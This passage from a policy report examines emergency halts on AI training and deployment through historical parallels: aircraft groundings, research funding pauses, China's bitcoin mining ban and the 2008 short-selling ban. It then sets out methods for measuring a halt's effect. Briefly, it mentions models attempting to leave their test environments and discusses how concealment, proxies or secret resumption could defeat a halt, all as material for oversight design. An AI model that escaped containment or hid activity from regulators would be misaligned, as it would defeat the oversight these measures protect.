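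| Operators | Three US airlines; dozens abroad | Four companies | Several companies at 33 wells | Usually one developer and its cloud partners | A few at the frontier; many with smaller runs |
| Inspectors already in place | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few, and mostly voluntary | Few, and mostly voluntary |
| Restart terms at the start | A general test only | An end date, but no conditions | An end date; safety conditions came later | None in June 2026 | No comparable halt yet |

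A hosted AI model is at least as easy to stop as a fleet of airliners. Its provider can withdraw it from every country at once, while grounding the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide required dozens of regulators to act. The comparison is much weaker for training, which outsiders cannot easily see and no licensing system covers.

Licensing may matter more than visibility. An airline needs the FAA's continuing approval for everything it flies, so defying the agency over one aircraft model could put the rest of its fleet at risk. An American AI developer needs no general licence to operate, so the government has to rely on fines, prosecution or its influence as a customer. Licensing also gives officials technical records and a standard for judging repairs. The FAA had both and still took 20 months to approve the MAX's return. Anthropic got Fable back in 18 days, partly because the two sides negotiated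 the terms with no established standard to meet.

The comparison with aircraft fails for copying, because someone with access to a model's weights can quickly duplicate the model and run it from another country, which nobody can do with a grounded plane. Models may also be harder to repair. Engineers could identify the MAX's faulty flight-control software and test a correction, but developers may never be able to remove every jailbreak from a model.

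An AI developer may also lose its lead over competitors during a pause, whereas the oil is still under the seabed when a drilling moratorium ends.

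## Halts on research, cryptocurrency mining and short selling

Governments and courts have suddenly halted publicly funded research, bitcoin mining and short selling. Unlike airliners and reactors, which regulators can easily find, these activities can move abroad, continue in secret or be replaced by substitutes, and the same may be true of AI training.

| | Stem-cell funding, US, 2010 | Virus-research funding, US, 2014–2017 | Bitcoin mining, China, 2021 | Short selling, US, 2008 |
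|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Court injunction | The government's control over its own grants | Provincial and national orders | Emergency order under a 1934 law |
| Speed | Same day | Same day for new grants | Weeks | Overnight |
| Compliance | The funding agency obeyed | Compulsory for new federal money, voluntary for other work | Reported mining fell to zero, then partly returned | Down about 77% in the largest stocks |
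| Displacement | Private and state money remained available | Private and foreign laboratories could continue | Large moves abroad and underground | Little sign of any |
| Measured effect | Too short to show in publications | No good estimate | World total fell sharply, then recovered in about six months | Trading became more expensive; no clear support for prices |
| Lifting | Appeals court, after 17 days | New review policy, after 38 months | Still in force | Expired after 14 trading days |

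### Seventeen days without stem-cell grants

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell, but scientists have to destroy an embryo to obtain them. In July 2009 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines that let it fund more work on these cells. Opponents sued, citing the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a 1996 law that bars federal spending on "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed", according to California Healthline's *Court Issues Stay on Ruling To Limit Funding for Stem Cell Research*.

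The judge, Royce Lamberth, at first dismissed the case, ruling that none of the plaintiffs had standing to sue. The appeals court held that two of them, the scientists James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, did have standing because they competed with embryonic stem-cell researchers (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Sherley v. Sebelius*, 2010). Their suit therefore led to a halt that the government opposed.

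On 23 August 2010, Lamberth issued a preliminary injunction that barred the agency from "taking any action whatsoever" under the guidelines and from otherwise funding the research they covered, according to an NIH notice (2010). Because the order went to the body that paid for the research, compliance did not depend on hundreds of separate laboratories. The June 2026 letter similarly went to the company that ran the model.

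Religion Clause's *DC Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction Against Stem Cell Guidelines* (2010) reports that government lawyers said the injunction would ruin dozens of projects and waste millions of dollars. Lamberth replied that they were wrong about much of this "parade of horribles", and indicated that his order did not affect projects that already had their funding, according to Religion Clause's *Court Refuses To Lift Preliminary Injunction Against Stem Cell Funding Guidelines* (2010). Both could be partly right, because a laboratory that already had its money could continue, while one waiting for its next yearly instalment might have to abandon living cell cultures that it could not simply restart later.

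On 8 September the government asked the appeals court to suspend the injunction. The court did so the next day while it considered the request, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court temporarily lifts stem cell research ban* (2010). On 28 September it extended the suspension for the whole appeal, and in April 2011 it overturned the injunction.

This halt lasted 17 days, almost as long as the suspension of Fable 5. Scientific papers take months or years to produce, so a 17-day gap would hardly show in the number published. Any study of a short halt on AI research would have the same problem if it relied on publications.

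### What happened after the 2001 limits

An earlier restriction lasted long enough for its effects to be measured. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. The policy was not a complete halt, and *Growing Stem Cells*, an early draft by Furman, Murray and Stern, points out that it also allowed the first federal funding for the field. They consider it a useful experiment because nobody had anticipated its exact form.

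Using a difference-in-differences analysis of publication data, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated in the published version of *Growing Stem Cells* that US output of embryonic stem-cell research was 35% to 40% lower than it would otherwise have been, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. They found that the later recovery came mainly from researchers at elite American institutions and Americans who worked with foreign partners.

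The estimate is somewhat uncertain because scientists first isolated these cells only in 1998, and three years of data are a weak basis for predicting how fast the field would have grown. The pattern of recovery is still plausible, since large universities could raise other money more easily than small ones.

Scientists could legally use private money, but they had to set up laboratories with separate staff and equipment to do so, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. Fred Gage, a researcher at the Salk Institute in San Diego, told the magazine that he was limiting his work in the field because of the time this took.

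*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the policy had increased total funding by prompting states, companies and charities to contribute. California's voters, for example, approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004. That money may explain part of the recovery, but it could not undo the delay of the first few years.

A funding halt leaves private and foreign work unrestricted unless the government has some other power over it. This would be a serious weakness in a funding halt on AI, because frontier developers get their money from investors and customers. If the US government stopped funding AI research, university laboratories would lose grants while OpenAI and Anthropic kept training models.

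### The pause on dangerous virus experiments

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more able to cause disease. The pause covered research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. Safety incidents at government laboratories had led officials to reconsider the risks, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014).

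The government needed no court or new law because it was withholding its own money. It asked scientists already doing such experiments to stop voluntarily, whoever funded the work, according to BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014). Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reports that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed.

Much of the uncertainty was about which experiments the halt covered. The Congressional Research Service describes the test as whether a project was intended to make a virus more harmful or transmissible in mammals. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first identified 18 projects that might be covered, then asked the lead scientists to assess their own work. HHS explained that the number could change because coverage depended on the details of each experiment and its results so far.

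Reportedly, officials had flagged 21 projects by the final count, and NIH exempted 10 of them from the halt. Some of the exempted work aimed to develop animals that scientists could use to study MERS and test treatments.

The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research, which it did after 38 months, in December 2017. Officials then began to review risky proposals individually before funding them. The pause achieved its immediate aim of giving the government time to write a policy, though the affected scientists could do little to speed that up.

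It is much less clear whether the pause made anyone safer. Laboratory accidents that start epidemics are so rare that three years without one would prove little. Private and foreign laboratories could also continue the work, and nobody appears to have produced a good estimate of how much moved to them.

### How China's mining ban showed up in public data

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Miners use specialised computers to guess repeatedly at the answer to a mathematical puzzle. Whoever finds a valid answer adds a "block" of transactions to a public record and receives new bitcoin. The network's hashrate is the number of guesses all miners make each second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

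In May 2021 China's central government promised to crack down on cryptocurrency mining, and over the following weeks provinces ordered mines to close. The authorities published a nationwide ban on 24 September. Accounts therefore date the ban differently. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts it in June, when the main closures happened, while Forkast (2022) describes crackdowns followed by a blanket ban in September.

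Nobody needed access to a Chinese mine to see the effect. The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty about every two weeks so that miners find a block roughly every ten minutes. Both the difficulty and the times of the blocks are public, which gives an estimate of the hashrate:

hashrate ≈ difficulty × 2³² ÷ average seconds between blocks

In late June 2021 the difficulty was about 20 trillion, so each block took an average of about 8.6 × 10²² guesses. A block every ten minutes would imply a hashrate of about 143 EH/s. If blocks arrived only every 25 minutes, it would be about 57 EH/s:

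8.6 × 10²² ÷ 600 ≈ 1.43 × 10²⁰ guesses a second

8.6 × 10²² ÷ 1,500 ≈ 5.7 × 10¹⁹ guesses a second

According to the Cambridge researchers, the total hash rate reached its lowest point, 57.47 EH/s, on 27 June. A single day's figure is imprecise because miners find blocks partly by luck. At one block every 25 minutes, chance alone would typically move the daily count by about 13%, but the fall was far larger.

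By 21 December the hashrate was back to 193.64 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.11 EH/s. Within six months, other capacity or the same machines running elsewhere had replaced the large part of the world's mining capacity that China had removed.

### Relocation and hidden mining

The Cambridge researchers used data from mining pools to find where the machines are, which the total does not show. Pools combine the computing power of many miners and share the rewards. Pool operators can see the internet address each miner connects from, and four pools gave the researchers aggregate data on their users' locations.

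Mining reported from China fell to effectively zero in July and August 2021. In September it jumped to 30.47 EH/s, or 22.3% of the world total. China's share was still 21.1% in January 2022, second only to that of the United States.

Forkast describes this surge as coming right after the blanket ban, but the ban was published only in late September, so the rebound is better evidence of how miners responded to the provincial closures.

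The Cambridge researchers doubt that so many machines could have started up in a single month. They think it more likely that many Chinese miners had kept mining through foreign proxies, which relay a connection and hide its origin. As miners grew more confident, they switched to proxies inside China, which gave them faster connections and slightly higher earnings.

The figures for other countries support this explanation. The reported shares imply that the world total was about 121 EH/s in August and 137 EH/s in September:

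42.74 ÷ 0.354 ≈ 121 EH/s (from the US figures for August)

30.47 ÷ 0.2229 ≈ 137 EH/s (from the Chinese figures for September)

The total therefore rose by only about 16 EH/s while China's reported hashrate rose by more than 30 EH/s, so reported mining outside China must have fallen by about 14 EH/s. Some foreign miners may have switched off, but the simplest explanation is that machines listed abroad in August had been in China all along. If so, China's reported zero was largely a measurement error.

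Underground miners used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over many small sites. Five years later the ban is still in force, but it has not eliminated mining. Bitcoin News cites an estimate by the mining company Luxor that China had about 14% of the world's hashrate in late 2025. At a world total of 1,100 EH/s, that would be about 155 EH/s, slightly more than the entire network had in January 2021. Newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so China's mines are not necessarily larger now than the whole world's were then.

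Other miners left China. Kazakhstan, which had cheap electricity and a border with China, hosted about 18% of the world's mining by August 2021. Repeated power cuts followed, and the government then raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones. The computing power used for mining in the US grew from 26.18 exahashes per second in June 2021 to 42.74 in August and 70.97 in January 2022.

The ban did not cause all of that growth. American mining had already increased by two-thirds between January and June 2021. China's share had also been declining before the crackdown, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021). A comparison with the month before the ban would therefore exaggerate its effect on where mining took place.

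Chinese officials wanted the ban to reduce financial risk and energy use. It probably did reduce mining inside the country, at least for a time, but its worldwide benefit is doubtful. The Cambridge researchers cite work suggesting that the ban made bitcoin's effect on the climate worse, because some miners moved from places with plentiful hydroelectric power to places that burned more fossil fuel.

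### How closely AI training resembles mining

A ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest available parallel to a halt on AI computing. Both activities require buildings full of specialised chips and large amounts of electricity. Owners can ship the chips abroad, where a government that bans the activity at home has no authority over buyers.

The greatest difference between mining and AI training is that the total amount of mining can be estimated from public data. A miner has to publish a valid block to get paid, so every block is evidence of the computing behind it. A developer can train a model for months without publishing anything, so if training stopped in one country and resumed in secret in another, no public statistic would change.

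The Cambridge map apparently missed a large amount of Chinese mining for two months, even with a public total and help from the mining pools. Regulators who halted AI training would start with less information, but they could use the power meters, chip registers and inspections that researchers have proposed for finding hidden training.

Mining is also easier to spread across many sites than AI training, because each mining machine can work alone with an ordinary internet connection. Reinforcement learning may narrow that difference.

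The owners' incentives differ too. Bitcoin machines are useless for almost anything except mining, so owners facing a ban had to move them, hide them or lose their income. AI chips can still serve customers while training is illegal, so a developer would have less reason to ship its hardware abroad, especially during a halt of only a few weeks.

After the mining ban, miners took about six months to relocate enough capacity to restore the world total, but some apparently disguised their locations within weeks. This suggests that relocation would matter mainly in a long halt, while concealment could undermine even a short one.

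### The emergency ban on short selling

A short seller borrows a share and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. Selling at $50 and buying back at $40 makes $10, minus fees. In September 2008, as banks were failing, regulators feared that short sellers were driving financial companies' share prices down unreasonably.

After the US stock market closed on 18 September 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned most short sales in 797 financial stocks, with immediate effect. The SEC used section 12(k)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, *Shackling Short Sellers*, 2013). The first order covered ten business days, and the law allowed the SEC to extend it to a maximum of 30 calendar days.

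Officials had prepared the order in a hurry. Its text gave the number of stocks covered as 799, but it listed only 797 and left out many financial companies. Over the weekend the SEC told the stock exchanges to decide which companies belonged on the list. The New York Stock Exchange added 32 on Monday and 44 on Tuesday, and the list came to include General Motors and General Electric, industrial companies with large lending businesses. Eight companies on the two main exchanges asked to be removed. An order against a class of AI models might need similar corrections if officials had to draw up the list overnight.

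The SEC exempted market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell so that other investors can trade, from its short-selling ban. Experience supported the exemption. When the New York exchange banned all short selling in 1931, including by market makers, buyers took advantage of the market makers' absence to push prices up.

Most traders obeyed. Boehmer and colleagues compared banned stocks with similar stocks that the ban did not cover. In the largest quarter of the banned companies, short sales fell from 28.2% of trading to 6.6%, a drop of about 77%. For all the stocks on the original list, a simple difference-in-differences calculation gives:

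(9.96 − 21.40) − (16.99 − 18.44) ≈ −10.0 percentage points

In the full analysis, which also includes stocks added later, the change is −10.7 points. Market makers, who were exempt, probably did much of the remaining short selling.

Traders could have switched to options, contracts that can pay out when a share price falls. A market maker that sells such an option usually shorts the share to protect itself, so a large switch would have kept short selling high. But short selling in the biggest stocks stayed low, and other researchers found little change in options trading volume. Short sellers had fewer good alternatives than bitcoin miners. They traded through regulated firms and exchanges that recorded every sale, and those firms could have lost their licences for breaking the ban.

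### Obedience without the intended result

The ban made the affected shares more expensive to trade. Boehmer and colleagues measured the effective spread, which is roughly the cost of buying a share and immediately selling it. For the largest companies, the spread averaged 0.29% outside the ban period and 0.76% during it, while the spread for comparison stocks rose from 0.23% to 0.30%. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed a rise of 0.35 percentage points to the ban, or $35 on a purchase and resale of $10,000 in shares. The smallest companies showed no clear change.

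The ban's effect on prices is harder to determine. Banned stocks rose by 6.7% on 19 September, compared with 3.5% for the comparison group, but the government also announced its plan to buy bad assets from banks that day, which was good news for the same companies. If the ban had been holding prices up artificially, the extra gain should have disappeared when short selling resumed, but it did not. Stocks added to the list later, when there was less other news, did not rise relative to their matches.

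Evidence from other countries helps to separate the effects of the ban from those of the bank rescue. *Short-Selling Bans around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2011) covers 16,491 stocks in 30 countries, where regulators introduced and lifted bans on different dates. Outside the United States, the study found no sign that the bans raised share prices, and some bans may have lowered them.

The bans also widened the gap between buying and selling prices. In the simplest comparison, a ban on all short selling by ordinary investors added 1.98 percentage points to an average gap of 4.05%. When Beber and Pagano included only countries that limited their bans to financial stocks, and adjusted for conditions on each day, the increase fell to 0.46 points. The widening is well supported, but its estimated size depends heavily on the comparison.

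Beber and Pagano found that short-selling bans hurt small companies more than large ones, while Boehmer and colleagues found no effect on the smallest American companies. One likely reason for the difference is that the US ban was so short that it accounted for only about 1% of Beber and Pagano's international data. Japan and South Korea, which had long bans on all stocks, accounted for 62%.

Beber and Pagano also found that prices absorbed new information, particularly bad news, more slowly during a ban. Rules that only required short sellers to disclose their positions worked better, and trading costs tended to fall where regulators introduced them. Likewise, an authority that wants to know who is running a dangerous AI model might in some cases do better to order disclosure before a halt.

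The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, had predicted that the ban would "restore equilibrium to markets". On 31 December 2008 he told Reuters that its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits and that the commission would not do it again. His later view fits the evidence better. The ban could have saved a particular bank from collapse without this showing in average share prices, but neither study gives any reason to think it did.

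The SEC's emergency ban was a mistake, but a time limit kept it short, because it could not have lasted beyond 30 days without new legal authority. The SEC extended the ban once and let it expire on 8 October, three business days after the bank rescue became law. Most other countries that Beber and Pagano studied kept their restrictions much longer. In June 2009, about a fifth of all the stocks in their sample were still under a ban on naked short selling, in which the seller does not borrow the share first. The United States also had a permanent rule against naked short selling, but the emergency ban was broader.

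## How the effect of a training halt could be measured

Economists could measure the effect of the short-selling ban because exchanges recorded every trade and most stocks were not covered. A halt on all frontier training would be harder to measure, because developers keep their training records private and there would be no unaffected frontier developers to compare them with. No authority appears to have stopped a whole frontier run, so no study has measured the effect yet. But researchers have modelled pauses and the catch-up that follows them, and public data on AI progress are good enough to estimate the smallest effect a study could detect.

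### From chips to consequences

A study of a training halt should measure five outcomes in order:

1. Computing stopped: the training computation, in chip-hours or FLOP, that developers covered by the order would have done and did not do.
2. Computing displaced: the part of it that moves to another developer, another country or a kind of training that the order leaves alone.
3. Delay in capability: how many days later a model with a given ability appears.
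4. Incidents avoided: accidents and attacks that would have happened without the halt.
5. Cost: the losses to developers, their customers and anyone who depends on them.

The first two outcomes give the net fall in training:

net fall = share covered × share that complies × (1 − share displaced)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an order covers 60% of the computing used for frontier training, that 95% of this stops, and that 30% of what stops moves elsewhere:

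0.60 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.40

Officials could truthfully announce 95% compliance even if training fell by only 40%. Perfect compliance would increase that reduction to 42%, while extending the order to 80% of the computing would increase it to 53%. If 60% of the halted training moved elsewhere, rather than 30%, the original 40% reduction would shrink to 23%.

Displacement is the hardest of these shares to estimate because the evidence is in places where the order does not apply. After China's mining ban, even the mining pools' data probably recorded many machines in China as being abroad. Chips that switch from training to serving customers do not count as displaced.

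### Eighteen days on a capability index

The best-known public measure of overall AI progress is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. The best model's score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, Epoch AI estimates. If all progress stopped for 18 days, the length of the June 2026 suspension, the loss would be:

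15 × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.7 points

The trend is uncertain. A December 2025 edition of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave a 90% interval of 13 to 18 points a year, which would make the loss 0.6 to 0.9 points.

Re-estimation alone can move a score by more than that. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* but 153.06 in Epoch AI's later table. The same table gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.48, with a 90% interval from 159.33 to 165.76. The interval extends about three points, or about 11 weeks of progress, in each direction. Companies' published test results can change too. OpenAI altered several of GPT-6 Astra's benchmark figures after launch, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

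A gap of two points would stand out a little better, but it would take a complete standstill of about seven weeks:

2 ÷ 15 × 365 ≈ 49 days

If training fell by only 40%, and progress slowed in proportion, the halt would have to last about 17 weeks.

Even then, an analyst could be misled, because the record moves in steps. After OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, twelve models set new records by June 2026, at a median interval of 52 days, so seven weeks without a new record is normal. Only one interval was shorter than 18 days. GPT-4 held the record for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI. Fable 5 set a record on 9 June 2026, and no model released by 2 August beat it in Epoch AI's table. An analyst could attribute that gap to the June order, although the order left Anthropic free to train.

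Researchers have methods for finding a change in the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* applies them to four series, including its own index and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024. Both changes were large and lasted for years, yet their estimated dates are six months apart. A dip of a few weeks would be much harder to find.

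The index may also fail to measure the abilities people care about. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

A short halt would be far easier to see in the developer's own records than in the index. If a run was due to reach 5 × 10²⁵ operations on 1 March but got there on 16 March, it is 15 days late. Researchers would still have to estimate how much the delay to that one run delayed progress in what AI can do.

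### Catching up after a halt

"Overhang" is the usual word for the chips and ideas that build up during a pause and allow faster progress afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. After a halt, a laboratory may catch up to an underlying curve of progress, so that the halt causes no lasting delay, or it may progress at the old rate and stay behind by the full length of the halt. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

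Developers make up some of the lost time during the halt if the order permits data generation and small experiments. If progress continued at a third of its normal rate (an invented figure), an 18-day halt would delay development by 12 days.

The developer can catch up further when training resumes, because it will have kept installing chips and may have saved money or earned more from customers. It can also give training a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that laboratories could keep increasing training computation fivefold a year for another year or two this way, even if their total computing grew more slowly.

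Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a formula for how much of a delay survives. In Gan's scenario a developer's computing doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles once a year. If research stops completely and then resumes with its usual share of the chips, then, with all times in months:

2^(actual date ÷ 12) = 2^(planned date ÷ 12) + 2^(start of halt ÷ 12) × (2^(length of halt ÷ 12) − 1)

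For a short halt this is close to:

remaining delay ≈ length of halt × 2^(−months from halt to planned date ÷ 12)

An 18-day halt would delay the next advance by the full 18 days, an advance due a year later by 9 days, and one due 18 months later by about 6 days. The delay is shorter for later advances because the research lost during the halt is small compared with what the same laboratory can do later with many more chips. A 12-month pause at the start of Gan's 18-month scenario would delay the final milestone by about five months.

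These figures depend on the assumed growth in computing, which is a judgement rather than an estimate. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looked for similar catch-up in other technologies and acknowledged that nobody knows whether it would happen with AI.

Other effects could make the delay longer than the halt. Researchers might leave for a competitor, or a developer might lose its place in the queue for new chips. An order that also barred employees from using existing models would slow the research that remained legal. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi cites METR's November 2026 estimate that AI makes research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. If that is right, and the order eliminated the whole gain, 18 days of permitted research would produce about as much progress as 9.5 days with the models.

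A lasting fall in investment could matter more than any of this. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that the time horizon grows in proportion to computing, so halving the growth rate of computing would halve that of the time horizon. If a halt frightened investors and made computing grow 10% more slowly for a year, AI would end the year about 36 days behind the old trend, twice the length of the halt.

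The evidence for this rule is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of models, and they assume that AI cannot speed up its own development enough to avoid needing more computing power. But a study that stopped measuring when training resumed would miss such an effect.

Delay also changes the gap between competitors. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81% of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these are left to copy as the gap closes.

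The same model gives a different result for a joint pause in which both sides keep adding chips. After 24 months, a follower that secretly resumed would need only 5.7 months to reach the leader's frozen position. Both figures come from an illustrative calibration, but they are a reason for a study to record how fast each developer could advance when a halt ends, as well as how many days each one lost.

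### Counting incidents that did not happen

Rare harms are as hard to measure as small delays. Suppose that serious AI incidents happen independently at an average of two a month, again an invented figure. In 18 days the expected number is about 1.2, and the chance of seeing none at all is about 30%:

24 × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.2

e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30

A halt without incidents would have to last about 46 days before the probability of seeing none by chance fell below 5%. If the halt only halved the rate of incidents, it would have to last about ten months for an analyst to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold.

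A halt on training leaves existing models running, so the timing of its effects differs from that of a halt on deployment. Accidents during training and testing, such as the Hugging Face breach, could become less frequent immediately. Incidents involving the delayed model would have begun only after its release, so an analyst has to look at the days when it would have been available but was not. If the model came out ten days late and would have caused two incidents a month, the halt prevented about 0.7 of an incident.

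The study could instead count a more common event, such as attempts by models to leave their test environments. A developer that normally records 200 attempts a month would expect about 118 in 18 days, and chance alone would rarely reduce that number by a fifth.

Reporting can also change for reasons unrelated to a halt. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos, with signs that AI was finding flaws in large numbers. Defenders may be about to repair a disclosed flaw, so a fall in disclosures during a halt could be bad news. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for signs that AI had sped up discovery. A study of a halt could use similar records if it separated useful discoveries from harmful ones.

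### The period over which costs are counted

A halt on training may benefit customers at first, because the developer can use the idle chips to serve them, but it harms them later by delaying better models. The estimated effect on customers therefore depends heavily on the period an analyst measures.

One policy in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* has the developer put all its chips into safety research for 7.5 months, then resume development with a larger share for safety than before. Customers lose about half the value they would have received over two years but only 4.1% over five, because normal service resumes once development is complete and computing has grown enormously by then. Gan reports this loss separately from the reduction in catastrophic risk, without converting one into the other. Keeping them separate also makes sense for a real halt, since any exchange rate between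 lost services and avoided disasters would be more controversial than either figure.

### Designs without a control group

Difference-in-differences requires a comparison group that the halt did not affect. If every developer stops on the same day, researchers have to base their comparison on the timing or scope of the order, earlier data, or forecasts.

An authority could stagger the order, for example by drawing lots to halt three of six developers on 1 March and the other three on 15 March. Researchers could then compare the two groups for two weeks. However, there are only 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so even if the halt had no effect, there would be a one-in-20 chance that the three halted first all slowed down more than the others. Officials facing an emergency would also be reluctant to let half the developers continue for two more weeks. They might more easily accept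 a staggered return, like that of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

If an order halts only some work, such as pretraining above a size limit, researchers can compare the forbidden work with the permitted work. But chips and staff move from the forbidden work to the permitted work, which makes the halt look more effective than it was. Each chip that moves is counted twice in the comparison, as a loss to the forbidden work and as a gain to the permitted work.

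An interrupted time series uses the past as the comparison. The analyst fits a trend to data from before the halt, extends it, and measures how far the later data depart from it:

outcome = starting level + trend × time + change during the halt + lasting change afterwards

This would work well for computing, because hourly logs would give 432 readings in 18 days and a real stop would be obvious, although neighbouring hours are too similar to count as separate evidence. It would work badly for the capability index, which might not produce a single new record in that time.

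The main weakness of this method is that halts usually follow an alarming event, which would make developers more cautious even without a legal order. OpenAI paused much of its own training after the Hugging Face breach. If a court had ordered a halt that week, an analyst using a simple time series would have attributed the whole drop in training to the order.

Forecasts registered before a halt can address part of the problem. Developers and independent forecasters would predict when each planned run would finish and how the model would score if there were no halt, then deposit their forecasts with an outside body so that nobody could change them later. Such forecasts could have let outsiders check the pretraining delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026. Whitfill and colleagues' web tool, which predicts a model's time horizon from planned computing use over time, could supply one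 independent forecast.

A forecast is useful only if its usual error is known. If developers' completion dates are typically wrong by 20 days, an 18-day delay to one run means little. The average of 16 such forecasts would typically be wrong by only 5 days if the errors were independent:

20 ÷ √16 = 5

In practice, a chip shortage could delay every run at once, so the average would be less accurate than that. Developers might also register optimistic dates to make any halt appear to cause a longer delay. An authority could discourage this by collecting forecasts routinely and publishing how accurate each company's were when there was no halt.

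Registered forecasts are probably the best source for estimating how much delay a halt caused, and chip logs collected over time are probably the best source for measuring how much computing it stopped. Both methods depend on records that someone began keeping before the halt was ordered.

### Records to keep before a halt

| Record | What it helps to measure | Who could hold it | Main weakness |
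|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours by purpose, total operations in each run, checkpoint dates | Computing stopped and displaced | Developers and cloud companies, with sealed copies at a regulator | Developers may mislabel work |
| Training schedules and forecasts | Delay | An independent body | Optimistic or strategic dates |
| Incidents and near misses | Incidents avoided | A public safety agency | Changes in what people report |
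| Requests, active customers and revenue for each model | Cost, and switching between models | Developers and the cloud companies that resell their models | Commercially sensitive |
| Staff time, experiments and merged code | Research that continues during the halt | Developers and evaluators working inside them | Staff misjudge their own productivity |

Staff surveys are a poor substitute for logs. METR (2026) reports that people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

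Logs also need interpretation, because a halt that halved code output would not necessarily halve research output. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies at least a doubling of each researcher's effective output, assuming the code was as good as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

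The categories in the computing logs matter most when an order permits some research. If a pause allows safety research, for example, somebody has to distinguish that work from research that makes models more capable, and a single experiment can be both. Officials and developers would need to agree on the categories in advance and use them long enough to learn what a normal month looks like, preferably for the whole period between one major model and the next.
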